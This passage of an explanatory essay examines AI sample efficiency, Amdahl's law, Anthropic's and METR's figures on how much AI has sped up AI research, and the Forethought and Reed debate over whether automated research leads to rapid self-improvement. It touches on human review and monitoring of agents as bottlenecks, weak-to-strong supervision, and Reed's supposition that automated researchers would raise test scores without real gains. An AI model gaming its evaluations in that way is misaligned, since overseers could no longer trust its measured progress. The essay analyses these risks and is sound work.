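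The gain was larger for teaching mathematics to an existing model. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens and then combined averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion. About half of the improvement over ordinary training on 4 billion tokens came from smaller training batches and repeating the data, and the rest came from combining the models. This matters for Patel's point about new skills because it shows that developers may be using far more data than they need. But the model had already finished pretraining, and 4 billion tokens of mathematics is still 20 times the total Patel gives for a childhood.

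None of these savings comes close to closing the gap. Even multiplying the 5.17 by the 8.5 from the Chinchilla calculation, which would count some of the same gain twice, would only reduce a ratio of 50,000 to about 1,100. More radically, Gwern Branwen proposes training models with trillions of weights on small, varied datasets while making unusually large adjustments to the weights. He describes the idea as speculative.

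According to the LessWrong essay, most further savings in data will probably require more computation. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining computation grows fourfold, so developers will have a growing reason to use extra computation to save data.

### When inefficient learning still pays

It would never be worth training a person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent programmer, but Patel points out that it can be worth training a model that way, because every copy shares what the model learns. If teaching a model a skill costs $100 million, that comes to 10 cents a session over a billion sessions, but $10,000 a session if only one company needs the skill and uses it 10,000 times.

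Inefficient learning therefore matters least for common tasks, and Patel cites AI companies' rapid revenue growth as evidence that such tasks are worth a great deal. According to the LessWrong essay, models could automate many jobs even if they always needed 100 times as much data as people. People would keep an advantage where automation costs more than their wages and the work changes faster than developers can retrain a model.

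Developers can buy more data only if the examples exist. A new employee can learn from the only three complaints a customer has made, but a developer cannot buy another thousand from that customer. Some jobs involve more work like this than others. Patel thinks software engineering involves enough unfamiliar problems that he would bet on more demand for human engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

He says that AI companies plan to deal with such jobs by first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. That would require systems that still learn inefficiently to discover how to learn better.

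## Automating AI research and the limit set by the slowest part

How soon automated researchers could find better ways for models to learn depends partly on how much research speeds up when AI does most but not all of the work. "Bottleneck" here means the part of a process that has not sped up and therefore limits the pace of the whole.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives that limit. Suppose that a job takes one unit of time and that a share p of it goes to work that AI can do s times faster. That work now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p, so

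overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work sped up | Speed-up on that share | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 times | 1.2 times |
| 25% | Unlimited | 1.33 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 80% | Unlimited | 5 times |
| 99% | 10 times | 9.2 times |
| 99% | Unlimited | 100 times |

In February 2026, Amodei estimated that AI had sped up work at Anthropic by 15–20%. The top of that range could come from tripling the speed of a quarter of the work or from speeding up four fifths of it by 26%, so an overall figure does not show how much of the work AI has taken on.

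Patel had asked Amodei why the company with the best coding model does not pull away from its rivals, if such models help so much. Amodei answered that the gain had only just become large enough to matter. He expected it to keep growing, perhaps to 25% and then 40%. Citing Amdahl's law, he said that Anthropic first had to remove everything still keeping AI from closing the loop.

The formula assumes a fixed job whose parts are done one after another. A research company can work on several parts at once and take on work it would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. Since nobody would have spent those years on it, counting them as time saved would exaggerate the speed-up.

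### What AI's share of the work means

Anthropic publishes several figures on how much of its research and development Claude does.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026, low single digits before February 2025 | Lines that Anthropic adds to its production code |
| Work that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction, and a person supervises |
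| Work on which Claude at least "collaborates" | Over 90% in August 2026 | Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction, or leads it |
| Fully autonomous work | None in August 2026 | No person takes part |
| Output per researcher | About 4 times as much in March 2026 | The median guess of 130 research staff, compared with having no AI |

The three middle rows come from an index introduced in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated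 work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

These shares cannot serve as p in Amdahl's formula, because p is a share of the time that the work used to take. The share of code is especially misleading. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's whole output in 2024. Part of that remainder is automatically generated code, or code by Claude that the count missed. Even so, Claude can write 80% of a much larger total without taking over 80% of the old work.

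Patel raised a similar point with Amodei, using the example of compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. Compilers write all of those instructions, but nobody measures a programmer's productivity by that share. Amodei agreed, and called his own prediction that AI would write 90% of the code "a very weak criterion". Doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and setting up computers, would be a much stronger criterion.

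The poll of researchers comes closer to measuring speed, but Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The poll also covered only individual output, and a company whose researchers all work four times faster may still have to wait for its experiments. Anthropic once estimated that AI would have to raise productivity roughly ten times more than it had observed to double overall progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It takes the estimate to mean that people would have to work about 40 times faster, and guesses that about five times would be enough.

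By Amdahl's formula, speeding up people's work 40 times doubles the overall speed if that work is 51% of the process, and speeding it up five times does so if the share is 62.5%. These shares are fairly close, but the required speed-ups are far apart because a process that is only half human work can never go more than twice as fast, and each further gain near that limit requires an enormous increase in s. Any other way of making the conversion will also be sensitive to the share of people's work in the process.

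### An outside estimate of the speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Over 11 weeks, METR's team reviewed benchmark results for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

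On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the pace of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of it.

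Taken at face value, 80% of the additional 0.9 means that AI alone multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. By Amdahl's formula, AI would save about 42% of the time the work used to take. Amodei's February estimate corresponds to a saving of 13–17%. He was estimating productivity and METR measured gains on benchmarks, so some of the difference may not be real growth.

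*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The tasks are easy to check, which may make the improvement look larger than it is for ordinary work, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should.

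Still, the estimates have been rising. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

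Models that retain nothing they learn from their work have apparently sped up AI research a good deal, which is evidence against the strongest claims that continual learning is a bottleneck. But AI research suits these models unusually well, because much of it is code and many of its results come with a score.

### Where the remaining time goes

Anthropic's researchers told METR that progress comes mainly from people working with AI, and that fully autonomous contributions were still minor. In October, employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. If the polls were even roughly right, other parts of the process must have been holding research back.

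Checking is one of those parts. Suppose an engineer spends four hours writing a piece of code and a colleague spends one hour reviewing it, so eight pieces take 40 hours. If Claude writes all eight instantly, people still need eight hours to review them, and the work goes only five times as fast. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude produced more code.

The same thing has happened outside programming. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

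More reliable models would need less checking, so this bottleneck is partly a gap in ability. An automated reviewer already reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website, leaving the rest for someone else to find. Some checking is also a choice, because a company may want people to understand and approve what a very capable model does to its successor, even if they rarely find a mistake.

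Choosing what to work on is more clearly a gap in ability, but Claude does extremely well when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the size of these gains depends on how much the starting program can be improved.

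A more open-ended test concerned whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Claude-based agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

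Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly, and the results suggest that its models are getting better at avoiding poor directions but seldom improve on good ones. It found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

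Epoch AI's tests on its own work provide evidence from outside the big AI companies. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with an average score of 65%. This score is the share of a marking guide that their work satisfied, so it may be a poor measure of how often Epoch could have used the work without repairs. An Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, and the attempt failed on every task.

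Anthropic says it is unclear whether current methods can supply the missing judgement, but argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this well. If people only chose the direction of research, each of them could steer far more work. But if those choices took up even 5% of the original time, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 20 times.

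Computing power is a different kind of limit from judgement. Better judgement could reduce the number of experiments that are not worth running, but it would not make a given experiment finish sooner. Anthropic expects that if AI ever builds its own successors, the supply of computing power and improvements in how efficiently models use it will determine the pace.

Delays also arise outside the laboratory. Anthropic points out that greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed. Amodei told Patel that large firms take many months longer than start-ups to adopt even an easily installed tool such as Claude Code, because it has to pass legal and security reviews. Patel suspects that the real cause is often the models' lack of ability. He argued that companies still hire people even though hiring is more trouble than installing a model,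 which can read all of a firm's messages in minutes and can be copied if it works well. Both causes can delay adoption at once, but legal reviews do not explain why Patel, who needs nobody's approval, still hires editors.

METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting the conclusion. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He added that METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default.

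### Whether automated research would close the other gaps

Aschenbrenner expected data centres full of automated researchers to improve AI's algorithms until AI could solve robotics and many other problems. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defends a similar forecast against the objection that data will run out. It mainly argues that learning algorithms generalise well even though the networks they train do not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind used the same algorithm, AlphaZero, to train networks that mastered each game. Engineers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for sound and images.

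Automated researchers would not have to collect millions of examples of every job. They would use the data they have to design an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, which could then learn each job from about as much experience as a person gets. Forethought thinks companies could gather this experience in a few months.

Forethought concedes that several things would slow the research down. The first systems to match people at AI research will probably still learn inefficiently. They will understand today's methods because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When they invent a new method, no such material will exist, and one AI-written paper will not make up for it. Forethought calls the resulting slowdown a "paradigm tax". Developers also improve their data today by paying experts for demonstrations or by copying existing software. Once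 the systems are better than the experts, they will have to create superior examples themselves, which will take considerable computing power.

Forethought argues that these handicaps would delay progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose that three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. The argument depends on the handicap staying about the same. If it doubled at every step, perhaps because results became harder to check, the advances would take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as they would have without it. Each would then take 18 months, and progress would no longer accelerate.

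Forethought concedes that computing power could be a more serious limit. Some improvements to algorithms work well only at larger scales, so past progress may have depended on growth in computing power. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast without that growth, a rapid acceleration inside a data centre might never begin. Forethought also grants that a lack of data could delay the automation of research, because few records show good research judgement. Companies might have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job.

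Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, rejects the forecast itself. He accepts that AI research may become automated but thinks the result would be narrow, because most skills require practice and the problems to practise on exist only in the world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Isolated researchers could raise their systems' scores on every test they had without making the systems better at anything the tests only approximate.

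According to Reed, greater sample efficiency would not help where there is no relevant data. The internet contains the actual work of programmers, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions of the work or advice about it. A model that predicts every word of a politician's biography, for example, has not learned to win an election. Reed compares training on such text to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

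Reed thinks simulations would not fill the gap either. A system that does not yet understand a job cannot judge whether a simulation of that job is accurate. In a market, the information does not exist until people choose what to buy, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. He applies the same reasoning to continual learning. The researchers would need to try two learning algorithms on a wide range of real problems to find out which is better.

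Reed admits that part of this is a guess, and parts of it are overstated. AlphaZero's designers did not need a wide range of real problems to find an algorithm that worked on several games, and an AI company has many real tasks of its own. He is also wrong to treat the lack of data as decisive, since people learn to run campaigns and negotiate on the job from modest experience, and an algorithm that learned equally well could too. But AlphaZero had to play each game an enormous number of times, on a simulator that never made a mistake. Its success shows that one algorithm can work on different problems, but not that anyone can find one that learns from only a few campaigns.

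Forethought and Reed both expect AI to need experience of most jobs before it can do them, and think this experience has to come from outside the data centre. They disagree about whether a better learning algorithm can come first. If it can, collecting the experience might take months. If companies can develop such an algorithm only by putting their systems to work in many different jobs, progress will depend on how fast employers allow those systems into their workplaces and share the data.

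METR's finding fits either forecast, because Reed would also expect scores on well-defined tasks to rise quickly. Results on work that AI companies have not trained models to do would be more informative. If models improved as fast at negotiating or managing people as at programming, without training designed for those jobs, that would be strong evidence against Reed's argument.
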